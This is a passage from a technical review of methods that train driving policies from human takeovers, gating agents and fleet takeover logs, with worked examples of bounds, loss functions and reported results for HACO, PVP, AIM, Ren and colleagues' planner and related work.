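The gating agent receives the learned reward and the person's judgment of the call. From these it estimates the long-term value of calling the person and of leaving the student in control, and it calls the person if the value of calling is higher. Both estimates assume that the person and the student will continue to share the driving afterwards. An overtake that only the student can complete therefore need not get a low value, whereas under TS2C it can.

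The student loses 1 point for the step before each call and gets nothing otherwise, so it learns to avoid situations in which the gating agent would ask for help. Because it doesn't copy the person, a clumsy correction affects it only through the position the car is in when the student regains control. But the student depends entirely on the gating agent's judgement. If the gating agent never calls in some kind of dangerous situation, the student gets no sign that anything was wrong.

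Xue, An and Yan prove that the mixture falls short of the better of the person and the student by at most 2ε_r/(1 − γ)², where ε_r is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000 × ε_r. With true rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.005 allows a shortfall of 100 points, so this guarantee too is of little practical use.

The first tests of AGSA used simulated robots, with neural networks in place of the human teacher. On a scale where 100 roughly matches a reference expert, AGSA scored 114 on a walking robot with a teacher at about 15% of the expert's level. RLIF, a method in which the teacher decides when to intervene, scored 115 with that teacher, but only 66 with the best teacher, compared with AGSA's 129. These tests favour AGSA somewhat because the simulated comparisons came from the true reward, so even teachers that moved badly judged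 well.

The gating agent accounts for much of the result. When Xue, An and Yan replaced it with a switch based on the student's uncertainty, the average score on the walking robot fell from 118 to 18. The score fell to 36 without the comparisons between stretches, and to 100 without the verdicts on calls. Like Hoque and colleagues, they argue that a switch based on uncertainty misses dangers in familiar places.

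The participants in a test with real people were college students who knew how to use keyboard controls but had little or no experience of MetaDrive. Random delays and changes of speed made the task harder, to imitate remote driving. Each method in the table was trained for 20,000 steps. PVP and RLIF rely on a person who watches throughout and takes over when they see fit, while EnsembleDAgger requests help when the student policy is uncertain.

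| Method | Steps that needed a person | Violations in training | Test return | Violations per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 40% | 51 | 264 | 5.8 | 40% |
| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 170 | 3.9 | 19% |
| PVP | 100% | 64 | 175 | 6.1 | 17% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 87% | 55 | 38 | 8.4 | 0% |

AGSA's student completed twice as many drives as the next-best student and needed far less of people's time. It had more violations per drive than RLIF's student, but it got further, and the two had about the same number of violations relative to return. Neither drove well compared with EGPO's student, which did far better in the same simulator but had a strong expert, a reward and ten times as many steps.

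The participants also found AGSA much less demanding, rating the concentration it required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) likewise gives the burden of constant monitoring as the main reason to let the learner ask for help. But a person who isn't monitoring can't correct the gating agent when it fails to call for help. AGSA's 51 violations amount to one in about 390 steps, which would be far too many on a road.

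The timing of the calls is another obstacle. At five decisions per second, a four-step correction lasts 0.8 seconds. That may work in a simulator that the participant can pause, but a driver on a road could hardly grasp the situation in that time. Longer corrections did not help with the simulated teachers. When corrections lasted ten steps instead of four, the average score on a hopping-robot task dropped from 94 to 31.

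*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods in which the learner asks for help, noting that badly timed requests can disrupt smooth movement. It adds that these methods typically have no way to keep to a strict budget of human feedback. ThriftyDAgger is a partial exception because the supervisor sets a target rate for requests.

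### Weak demonstrations and imperfect rewards

The problem with a disagreement-based switch also arises in methods without one. Many developers first train a policy on demonstrations and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the demonstrated behaviour. *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations* points out that when the demonstrations are poor, this penalty restricts exploration too much. A student that has learned from cautious drivers would incur this penalty every time it tried to overtake.

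One remedy is to let the teacher improve as well. *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a guiding policy on a small number of imperfect demonstrations and uses it to direct the student's exploration. The two policies update each other, so the student does not remain tied to the caution of the original demonstrators. TS2C keeps its teacher fixed, and does not update its estimates of V_t and Q_t after the warm-up. Yang and colleagues reported gains over earlier methods in simulated robots, football and drone flight, but did not test the method on cars.

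*Shared Autonomy with IDA* applies the same ideas with a human driver in place of the student. A software copilot assists the driver and has to decide when to override them, and the paper relates this decision to TS2C's use of value estimates. A value-based switch is appealing here because a driver who merely does something unusual would keep control.

All of these methods need a trustworthy signal to make up for the weak teacher. In TS2C it is the reward, and in AGSA it is people's judgement of their own driving. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) considers the harder case in which both the reward and the corrections are flawed. For example, a reward for progress might teach a car to follow too closely, and a supervisor who brakes too hard might still show it that this is wrong. The paper reports that the corrections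 can keep the student from exploiting a faulty reward, while the reward helps it do better than the corrections. This is closer to a car company's situation, because its reward functions leave things out and the takeovers in its fleet logs come from ordinary drivers.

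## Takeovers by a person during training

Most of the teachers described so far were neural networks. A person who supervises the student's driving differs from them in ways that affect how safe training is and what the student can learn.

| | Learned teacher policy | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Can the student query it in any situation? | Yes, at every step | Only while the person is watching, and the answers are poor unless the person has the controls |
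| Does it report probabilities or values? | Action probabilities, and values if a network estimates them | No, only whether they took over and what they then did |
| How late does it react? | Within the same step, before the student's action reaches the car | After seeing the car move, often several steps later |
| Is it consistent over hours? | It treats identical inputs identically, but may judge similar scenes differently | Judgement varies with attention and from person to person |
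| What does it cost? | A long training run, then very little per query | Wages for every hour |
| Does it tire? | No | Yes, so researchers keep sessions to about an hour |

### What happens to the safety guarantees

EGPO's guarantee requires the probability that the expert would choose the student's action, and TS2C's requires the teacher's value estimates, but a person supplies neither. Both guarantees also assume that the switch checks each action before the car carries it out. A person sees the car's movement but not the proposed action, so a takeover comes after the mistake has begun. At ten steps per second, seven steps pass while a supervisor takes 0.7 seconds to react.

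Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, adapted EGPO's bound to a human supervisor. They added a term κ for unsafe actions that the person fails to stop:

V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [ε + κ + γεK/(1 − γ)]

As before, V is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, ε is the chance that the teacher's own action is unsafe, and K is the size of the range of actions the teacher accepts. With ε = 0.0001, κ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and K = 0.5, the bound is about 0.6 out of a possible 100. The published theorem mistakenly has ε² instead of ε in the last term, which would give 0.11, but the proof supports only the weaker bound. The proof also has the same gap as EGPO's proof when steering angles are continuous.

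A simpler bound comes from Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*:

undesired steps ≤ (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

Here κ is the share of all steps in which the student does something undesirable and the person does not intervene, ψ is the intervention rate, and ε is the person's own error rate while driving. Suppose a student makes mistakes on 5% of steps and the person misses a fifth of them, so κ = 0.01. If the person drives 30% of the time and errs on 1% of those steps, the bound is 1.3 undesired steps out of 100.

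Later in training, the student might make mistakes on only 1% of steps, with the supervisor driving 5% of the time. The bound would then fall to 0.25 if the supervisor stayed as alert as before, but it would be 0.55 if the supervisor grew bored and missed half the mistakes. A better student therefore makes training safer only if the supervisor stays alert, and people tend to become less attentive when they have little to do.

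### Four ways to interpret a takeover

Suppose the student drifts towards a row of traffic cones for two seconds. The person then takes the wheel, brakes and steers back to the middle of the lane. The learning algorithm needs a rule for what the student should learn from this.

HG-DAgger, a method from Kelly and colleagues, treats the takeover as a demonstration. It records only the steps in which the person drives, adds them to the dataset, and trains the student to copy them. The student started from 10,000 recorded human actions, and each of five rounds of takeovers added at most 2,000 more. The trained student and a plain behaviour clone then each drove a real car for roughly a kilometre. The student had no collisions and never left the road, while the clone had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little driving has limited statistical weight.

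In the cone example, HG-DAgger teaches the student how to get away from the cones, but not that drifting towards them was wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, prove that a student can imitate every recovery perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for one. Their method, EIL, treats the takeover as marking a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable driving. It learns a cost for each action from three kinds of evidence:

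- Steps that the person let pass should cost less than a fixed threshold.
- The last steps before the takeover should cost more than the threshold.
- During the takeover, the person's action should cost less than any alternative.

Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, about three metres of driving. If the student had driven 50 steps before the person intervened, the first 35 would count as acceptable. EIL can therefore learn from driving that HG-DAgger discards. But it also counts driving as acceptable whenever the supervisor doesn't intervene, so if the supervisor looks away while the student drives badly, EIL learns that the bad driving is acceptable.

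In one experiment, a person supervised a one-tenth-scale car as it learned to take a sharp right turn. EIL needed 311 steps of human driving out of 1,120 in total before the car reliably avoided collisions. HG-DAgger needed 223 out of 560, but its final policy weaved, with about 60% more jerky steering than EIL's. A behaviour clone still crashed after 1,680 steps of demonstration.

Spencer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the expert was a hand-tuned cost function, so they could control how readily it intervened. An expert that intervened too early kept the student from making instructive mistakes, and one that intervened too late gave it too little feedback. In a racing game, the expert was a trained network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human supervisor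 might have a similar effect.

RLIF gives the student a reward of −1 when a person starts a takeover and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the takeover. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an action that made the takeover inevitable ten steps earlier has a value of about −0.9. Like AGSA's student, RLIF's doesn't have to copy clumsy rescues, but it has to discover good driving for itself. Because the reward is never positive, the student also has an incentive to stand still, unless people take over when the car doesn't move.

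The remaining interpretation of a takeover is that the person's action was better than the student's in that situation. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), which Li, Peng and Zhou introduced, and Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) are both based on this ranking.

### How HACO learns without a reward

HACO developed from EGPO and replaces the expert network with a person. It learns a proxy for the expected return, Q(s, a), entirely from the person's behaviour, with no reward for progress or penalty for collisions.

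At every step of a takeover, the algorithm records both the person's action and the one the student would have taken. As in EGPO, training lowers the value of the student's action and raises that of the person's. To spread this information to other situations, HACO uses the ordinary update from reinforcement learning with the reward removed:

Q(s, a) ← γ × average of [Q(s′, a′) + bonus for varied actions]

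Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is an action the student might choose there. An action becomes more valuable if it leads to a situation where the student would act as people prefer. The bonus encourages the student to try different actions where the person doesn't object.

Like EGPO, HACO has to keep the student from provoking interventions, so it charges the student for takeovers. The cost is

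C = 1 − cosine of the angle between the student's action and the person's

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The cost is 0 if the person's and the student's arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the person steers left and brakes (0.7, −0.4). If the student is still accelerating straight ahead (0, 0.5), the cost is about 1.5. If the student has already begun to steer left and brake (0.6, −0.3), the cost is almost zero.

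Li and colleagues chose this formula because people react late. By the time the person takes the wheel, the student may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost of 1 would penalize the correction. HACO applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover because the student's action at that step triggered the takeover, so Li and colleagues take it to be the one that violated the person's intentions.

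As in EGPO, a second network estimates the total cost of future takeovers. The student maximises

proxy value + variety of actions − expected future takeover cost

When the student has already started to correct itself, the penalty is close to zero, so its earlier mistake also goes almost unpunished. The formula also ignores the size of an action. If the person brakes at full force and the student would have braked at a tenth of that, the two action vectors point the same way and the penalty is zero, so only the proxy value can teach the student to brake harder.

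The takeover penalty was essential in Li and colleagues' tests. Without it, the student drove straight for the edge of the road. A student trained with a flat penalty of 1 never left the starting point, and neither completed a single test drive. Li and colleagues also asked people to take over less often but drive for longer each time, and that student completed only 40% of its drives. Each comparison used a single training run, so chance may have affected the exact figures.

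### What an hour of supervision achieved

The experiments used MetaDrive, with 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. In every run, a real person with a steering wheel and pedals watched the simulated car throughout. Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times, with one person in each run, but don't report the total number of participants.

Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The person drove for 8,316 steps, or about 14 minutes, and their share of the driving fell as the student improved. The car had about 30 collisions during training, roughly a hundredth as many as with unguarded soft actor-critic. That is still about one collision every 100 seconds, which would be unacceptable with a real vehicle.

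Driving alone, HACO's student completed 83% of its test drives, with 0.79 collisions per drive. The people who provided demonstrations completed 98%, with 0.16 collisions per drive. Li and colleagues also trained a behaviour clone on an hour of these demonstrations, but it completed only 1% of its drives, so an hour of corrections was far more useful than an hour of recorded driving.

In CARLA, HACO's student learned from a top-down picture of the road in 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes. It and a student trained with PPO for 500,000 steps each completed 35% of their drives in an unfamiliar town. HACO's student had about 12 safety violations per drive, compared with 81 for PPO's.

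HACO's students were also overly cautious. They drove slowly and often gave way at junctions where they didn't need to. Li and colleagues attribute this to people usually rescuing a car by slowing it down. A student that sees people drive mainly during rescues will learn that good driving is slow. The test scores are consistent with this. The student trained with soft actor-critic completed about as many drives but earned a higher return, which includes a bonus for speed (387 against 349).

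### Fixed labels in place of a growing gap

HACO pushes the values of the person's and the student's actions apart without limit, so the value of an extreme action, such as a hard swerve, can keep rising each time it appears in training. PVP instead gives the person's action a target value of +1 and the student's rejected action a target of −1. It spreads these values to other steps with a reward-free update like HACO's, and has no separate penalty for takeovers.

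In preliminary tests, students trained with +1 and −1 as rewards learned nothing. A reward belongs to the action that the car carried out, which during a takeover is always the person's, so the algorithm can't use a reward of −1 for the student's action. It can use only the +1, which the student can collect by driving badly enough to keep the person in control.

PVP's update can still give a high value to an action that leads straight to a rescue, because it values an action by the best action available in the next situation, and the person's actions during a rescue are labelled +1. An action that leads to a rescue in five steps gets a value of about 0.95, while a safe action that leads to a demonstrated situation after 30 steps gets about 0.74. This may not cause much trouble, because participants were advised to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, which gave ordinary driving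 labels of +1 too.

Peng and colleagues recruited five people for the PVP study, all college students in their twenties with driving licences and video game experience. They practised until they had completed at least ten drives, then supervised the learners in random order. The table compares the learners they trained in MetaDrive using a keyboard. IWR (Intervention Weighted Regression) is a form of behaviour cloning that gives extra weight to takeovers.

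| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Collisions in training | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% |

PVP needed the least human driving and had by far the best final result, though not the fewest collisions. HACO's 14% success rate is the most surprising figure, since it had reached 83% in its own study. All three of HACO's designers also worked on PVP, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the drop. Possible reasons are that the supervisors used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel and that every method in the table except PVP had very few runs. Whatever the reason, a success rate from one group of supervisors with one control device is a poor guide to what another group would achieve.

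The way the student drives also affects the supervisor. HACO's student picks its actions partly at random, which helps it explore but makes the car jitter. Participants found this tiring and hard to correct. PVP's student doesn't act randomly, and participants rated PVP 4.7 on a scale where 5 means most relaxed, compared with 2.3 for HACO. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to PVP in CARLA, the human driving it needed rose from 6,600 to 12,300 steps, and the share of completed drives fell from 73% to 20%.

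PVP also trained a driver in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* in 16 minutes, with about 1,200 steps of human driving. Training this quickly still requires an attentive supervisor who demonstrates good driving. Counting only the steps a person drives understates their effort, because someone who drives for 14 of 50 minutes must also watch for the other 36.

### Learning when to ask

The person would have much less to do if the student could detect when it needed help, and takeovers provide some evidence of when that is. Kelly and colleagues measured how much several copies of the student network disagreed when a person took over, and used the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers as a danger threshold. In simulation, the finished student had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from a situation above the threshold as when it started from one below.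 The researchers used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, and left automatically handing control to the person for future work.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) introduced the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which learns during training when to ask an expert for help. The expert first watches two drives and takes over where necessary. AIM then trains a network to predict when the student needs help, with a target of −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the student's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. A version of PVP's update spreads these targets to earlier steps, so the student can ask for help before it reaches a difficult spot.

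The student asks for help when the prediction is above a threshold, which AIM sets so that about 5% of situations in the student's own recent driving would exceed it. The expert then drives until the student's proposed action is close to the expert's. As the student becomes more like the expert, fewer of its actions are labeled +1, and it asks less often. A switch based on uncertainty may keep triggering requests for help at a familiar bend that the student already handles well.

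In MetaDrive, each method was limited to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. AIM's student completed 82% of its test drives, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger's student completed 58%, HG-DAgger's 61% and PVP's 62%. The limit favours methods in which the student asks for help, because an expert who watches throughout, as in PVP, uses attention at every step. PVP therefore trained for 2,000 steps, while AIM trained for 7,700. This is a fair way to count a person's time, but the results don't show that PVP would remain worse after longer training.

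The "human" in these experiments was a neural network that had trained for 20 million steps. In the two opening drives, it took over whenever its action differed enough from the student's, the same rule AIM uses for its labels. The experiments therefore can't show whether AIM would learn to predict a real person's takeovers. Like SafeDAgger, AIM predicts disagreement with the expert, and a person wouldn't take over in many cases where the disagreement is harmless.

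Stand-in experts also seem much easier to copy than people. A behaviour clone of AIM's stand-in completed 33% of its test drives after 2,000 steps, while clones of real people in the PVP study completed 7% after 30,000 steps. HG-DAgger's student completed 61% after 2,000 steps with the stand-in, but about 4% after 50,000 steps with a person in the HACO study. The studies used different training settings, which may account for some of the gap. But a stand-in network's action depends only on numerical inputs that the student also receives, whereas a person looks at a screen, remembers what happened earlier and reacts with a delay. A method tested only on stand-ins will probably need much more time from a real supervisor than it needed from the stand-in.

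With AIM, as with AGSA, nobody watches the student between its requests for help. A developer could use AIM in a simulator to save people's time, but would still need a safety driver in a real car.

### Using one correction several times

Learning more from each takeover also reduces the person's effort. In the cone example, the student would probably have repeated its mistake over the next few steps, and HG-DAgger would need a demonstration at each one. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead applies one correction to a series of predicted situations.

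Before the student acts, the PPL method predicts where the car would go if it repeated the proposed action for a short stretch. The supervisor sees this path on a screen and takes over if it leads to a collision or off the road. This reduces late reactions, since the supervisor can respond to where the car is heading instead of waiting for a visible mistake.

The algorithm then assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the student's at each of the next L predicted positions. From each of these pairs, it trains the student to prefer the person's action by minimising

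loss = −log[pₕᵝ/(pₕᵝ + pₛᵝ)]

Here pₕ and pₛ are the probabilities that the student gives to the person's action and its own original action, and β sets how strongly differences between them count. Suppose β = 1, and the student gives its own action a probability of 0.6 and the person's 0.2. The fraction is 0.25 and the loss is about 1.4. If training lowers the probability of the student's action to 0.25 and raises that of the person's to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.4. The student also copies the person's real actions by ordinary behaviour cloning.

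L is hard to choose. If the person steers left to avoid the cones, steering left is probably still right a few steps later, but after 20 steps it might take the car off the other side of the road. A small L teaches the student little about the dangerous situations ahead, while a large L adds wrong labels. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the student falls short of the person, with one term for each of these problems and a third for errors in training.

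The prediction can also be wrong, because it assumes that the student will keep taking the same action. At the start of a bend, it may show the car running off the road even though the student would have turned in time. A supervisor who trusts the display would then take over unnecessarily, and the student would learn from preferences based on a mistake it was not going to make.

Cai and colleagues tested PPL on simulated driving and robot arms, with both neural networks and real people as experts. They report that PPL needed less monitoring and fewer demonstrations than earlier methods. With the predicted path, the supervisor also no longer has to imagine what the student will do next, which is a large part of monitoring it.

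### Training on a real vehicle

A supervisor can let a simulated car crash and start again, but on a real vehicle each missed takeover may cause damage or injury. The student also has to learn within the time that a person can reasonably supervise it. Li, Wang and colleagues at Tianjin University developed a version of PVP for these conditions in *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), and trained it both on an unmanned ground vehicle and in MetaDrive. People supervised the simulated training with a steering wheel.

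The H-DSAC method learns an average and a spread for each action's proxy value instead of a single number. The targets are still +1 for the person's action and −1 for the student's rejected one. If two actions both have an average of 0.5, but the first has a spread of 0.1 and the second has a spread of 0.6, the second action's consequences are less certain. Learning the range of likely values also helps prevent the algorithm from overestimating the values of actions, a common fault in reinforcement learning.

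The Tianjin group reports safe and efficient learning on the real vehicle within a practical training time, and argues that training there avoids the drop in performance that often follows a move from simulation to reality. However, H-DSAC's student chooses its actions partly at random, and in PVP's experiments such randomness tired the participants and worsened the results. H-DSAC uses a different algorithm that may cope better with randomness, but a jittery student would also be harder for its supervisor to keep safe on a real vehicle.

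## Learning from takeovers in cars on the road

Thousands of customers supervise a carmaker's driving software as they use it. Each time one of them takes over, the car can save a record, which the company can use to improve the next version. But customers take over for many reasons, and the record doesn't include the reason.

### What a takeover log contains

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. At every takeover, the car saves a log of the 30 seconds before and after. The log contains the camera and lidar data, the paths the software planned, and what the driver then did. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The rest concerned braking, traffic lights and other issues.

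Suppose the software is driving towards a junction when the driver takes the wheel and turns left. The software may have missed a planned left turn, or the driver may have decided to stop at a shop. The driver may also distrust the software at junctions and have taken over before it could start the turn. The log could look much the same in all three cases, though the software made a mistake only in the first. Even then, if the driver noticed the mistake late and swerved, their steering may be a poor example to copy.

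The log also doesn't show what would have happened without the takeover. If a driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody knows whether the software would have braked half a second later. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that networks trained on driving logs, in which people resolved most conflicts early, systematically fail to predict how dangerous situations unfold. The tests used dashcam footage from just before real accidents.

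### Moving the driver's correction earlier

Ren and colleagues discarded logs with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, which left 11,162 takeovers. They used these to retrain a planner that produces a six-second path ten times a second. Training needs a target path for each recorded moment. The simplest method, direct imitation, uses the path the car actually took.

Suppose the car is heading towards a street cleaner, and four seconds later the driver steers around him. The recorded six-second path consists of four seconds of the software's mistake and two seconds of the driver's correction. A planner that copies this path learns to keep heading towards the street cleaner for four seconds. Ren and colleagues therefore move the correction earlier. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, then

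shifted path at time s = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

With Δ = 2, the car starts to steer after two seconds instead of four. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the path start at the car's present position. Ren and colleagues create five such paths, with Δ from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and take the end of each from later in the log. They reject a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's present speed by more than 5 metres per second, or its direction by more than 30 degrees.

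Making a correction earlier does not always improve it. At 10 metres per second, a two-second shift makes the car turn 20 metres early. That may be right for avoiding a pedestrian, but on a sharp bend it could take the car over the kerb. In two of the four examples that Ren and colleagues show, some of the shifted paths leave the drivable area.

They therefore add the planner's own 32 proposals for that moment and three random variants of each. A variant stretches or shrinks the proposal forwards and sideways. For example, shrinking its length from 60 metres to 42 gives a slower version of the same manoeuvre. The recorded path and the five shifted ones bring the total to 134 candidates.

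A second network, the scorer, learns to rate the candidates in each scene. In normal driving and after a takeover, training raises the score of the candidate closest to the path the car took. In the six seconds before a takeover, this signal has only a tenth of its usual weight, and training also minimises

loss = ln[1 + exp(score of recorded path − average score of the others)]

This average gives more weight to high scores. If the recorded path scores 2 and the others average 1, the loss is about 1.3. If training lowers the recorded path's score to 0, the loss falls to 0.3. Nobody has to decide which of the other paths would have been right, which is useful because the car never drove them.

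This rule also lowers the scores of some good driving. If a six-second path starts half a second before a takeover, its last 5.5 seconds are the driver's own correction, but the rule marks the whole path as undesirable. It does the same when the takeover was needless. The scorer can probably compensate only if the software drove through many similar scenes without a takeover. Ren and colleagues don't separately test how well the scorer recognises needless takeovers.

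The highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This changes about 34% of the targets in that window. Ren and colleagues then retrain only the parts of the planner that propose and choose paths. The car doesn't need the scorer, so the update requires no extra computing power on board.

### How much the planner improved

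For the tests, Ren and colleagues set aside other takeover logs and rebuilt 596 situations from them using 4D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a moving scene from sensor data and can show it from new positions. Hardware faults invalidated nine cases, leaving 587 for the main comparison. The table gives the share of cases in which each planner succeeded. The case counts were calculated from the published percentages.

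| Situation | Cases | Deployed planner | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Bypassing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
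| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped overall but made cut-ins worse by five cases out of 245 and bypasses worse by one out of 49. These declines may be due to chance. The overall difference between direct imitation and the new method is larger, at 37 cases. In one of them, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The deployed planner braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier, at about 3.8, and stopped in time.

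The success rate depends on the settings. With three shifted paths instead of five, it fell from about 81% to 76%, hardly better than direct imitation. Using five random variants of each proposal instead of three lowered it to 79%, so more candidates were not always better. Ren and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmark they used for the main result, so the 81.60% may be slightly too high.

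Replacing the recorded path selectively also helped. Replacing it whenever any candidate scored higher changed 78% of the targets and lowered the success rate by about two points. A scorer that treated the recorded path as better than the planner's proposals, as if the driver were always right, led to a success rate of only 76%.

The other vehicles in these tests replay their recorded movements. If the retrained car brakes two seconds earlier than the original did, a real driver behind it would slow down, but the replayed car may run into it. The replay can also make a test too easy, for instance if the other drivers had already made room for the original car.

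A computer checks each drive for invalid paths and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs to determine whether it succeeded. A car that missed its turn without hitting anything could pass these checks, even though navigation was the largest category in the raw logs. Ren and colleagues report no road trial of the retrained planner. One corresponding author has an email address at Changan, a carmaker with an interest in cheap software updates.

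### Finding the reason for a takeover first

Before training on a log, other researchers have tried to work out why the driver took over. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for road users whose behaviour was rare in the driving policy's past experience. For each nearby road user, a network uses that experience to generate 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the road user's real position has a probability below 0.01% under these predictions, the method counts the behaviour as a reason for the takeover. If no road user behaved unusually, it discards the log as a casual takeover.

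Suppose a pedestrian who seemed about to wait speeds up and crosses, and the driver brakes two seconds later. DRARL treats the moment the pedestrian sped up as the start of the problem and recreates the scene in simulation. The pedestrian speeds up as recorded in some training runs and follows a model that reacts to the car in others, so that the policy doesn't learn to stop for everyone near the kerb.

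Zhou and colleagues drew on 2,843 takeovers from on-road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They used the CARLA simulator to rebuild 100 cases of people rushing across the road and 100 of vehicles cutting in, and trained a policy on fewer than 5% of them. That policy passed 82% of the crossing tests and 81% of the cut-in tests, compared with 55% and 58% for a policy trained on plain replays of the logs. The replay-trained policy may have learned to avoid one recorded movement instead of the general danger.

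When Zhou and colleagues treated the takeover itself as the start of the problem, the policy hardly improved, because the mistake had already happened by then. Ren and colleagues' earlier corrections address the same difficulty. Going back further is not always better, and choosing the starting moment at random produced an overcautious policy that got stuck in 39% of the crossing tests.

The method correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving. But a log contains many frames, and one false alarm is enough to make a needless takeover appear to have a reason. If errors were independent, a five-second log with two frames per second would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away raised the accuracy to 99.7%, which would reduce that chance to about 3%.

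DRARL looks for the reason for a takeover only in the behaviour of other road users. If the software misses a turn on an empty road, the method classes the driver's correction as casual and discards it. It would probably discard many of the navigation takeovers in Ren and colleagues' logs, including those where the software was at fault.

### Takeovers without human drivers

University researchers have few real takeovers to study because companies seldom publish their logs. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates takeovers in CARLA, with the rule-based expert PDM-Lite as the driver. PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the planner's by more than a set amount. Each takeover has a known cause, which avoids the main difficulty with real logs.

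The planner first learns to copy PDM-Lite's corrections, then to prefer them to its own choices. Over several rounds of new takeovers and retraining, its driving score on the Bench2Drive benchmark rose from 61.8 to 71.4, and the share of routes it completed without a violation rose from 25% to 41%. The gains stopped after the fourth round, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the planner's limited inputs. For instance, it could detect traffic lights but did not explicitly recognise their colour.

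Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also used PDM-Lite, but their method, TakeVLA, learns from the second before a takeover as well. Their planner is a vision-language-action model, which writes a short description of what to do and then plans a path to match. Before the takeover the expert isn't driving, so there is no correct path to copy. The researchers instead train the planner to write an urgent description, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The planner then practises in simplified two-second copies of the scenes, with penalties for collisions and for straying from the expert's path.

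After three rounds, the driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7. The average time to collision, which measures how much time the car leaves for a late reaction, rose by 11.8%. Much of that gain came from adding descriptions of the second before the takeover, which raised the average from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds in the first round.

Gao and colleagues also varied the share of takeover data in training. The planner did best when 20% of the examples were takeovers and worst when all of them were. Lu and colleagues likewise found that behaviour cloning needs easy examples as well as hard ones.

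A developer can also look for dangerous scenes without waiting for a takeover. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a trained planner through recorded traffic to find where its planned path would hit something or leave the road. It reconstructs those scenes and uses a second model to generate hundreds of variations in how the other road users behave. It then trains the planner in these scenes by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from how it originally drove.

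*World Engine* tested a commercial driver-assistance system whose planner had trained on over 80,000 hours of driving. Extra practice on generated scenes reduced the planner's collision rate by up to 45.5% in a simulator with more than 10,000 scenarios. In experiments on public data, this practice improved performance in rare situations much more than doubling the original training data did. The researchers released their code, so outsiders can check the public-data experiments, but the commercial results depend on a private system. Huawei employees took part in the work.

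*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that World Engine's scenes all come from existing logs, and proposes adding new road users to reconstructed scenes to create situations the logs lack. World Engine also doesn't use the driver's corrections, which can teach a planner behavior that is hard to write into a reward, such as how much room to give a street cleaner.

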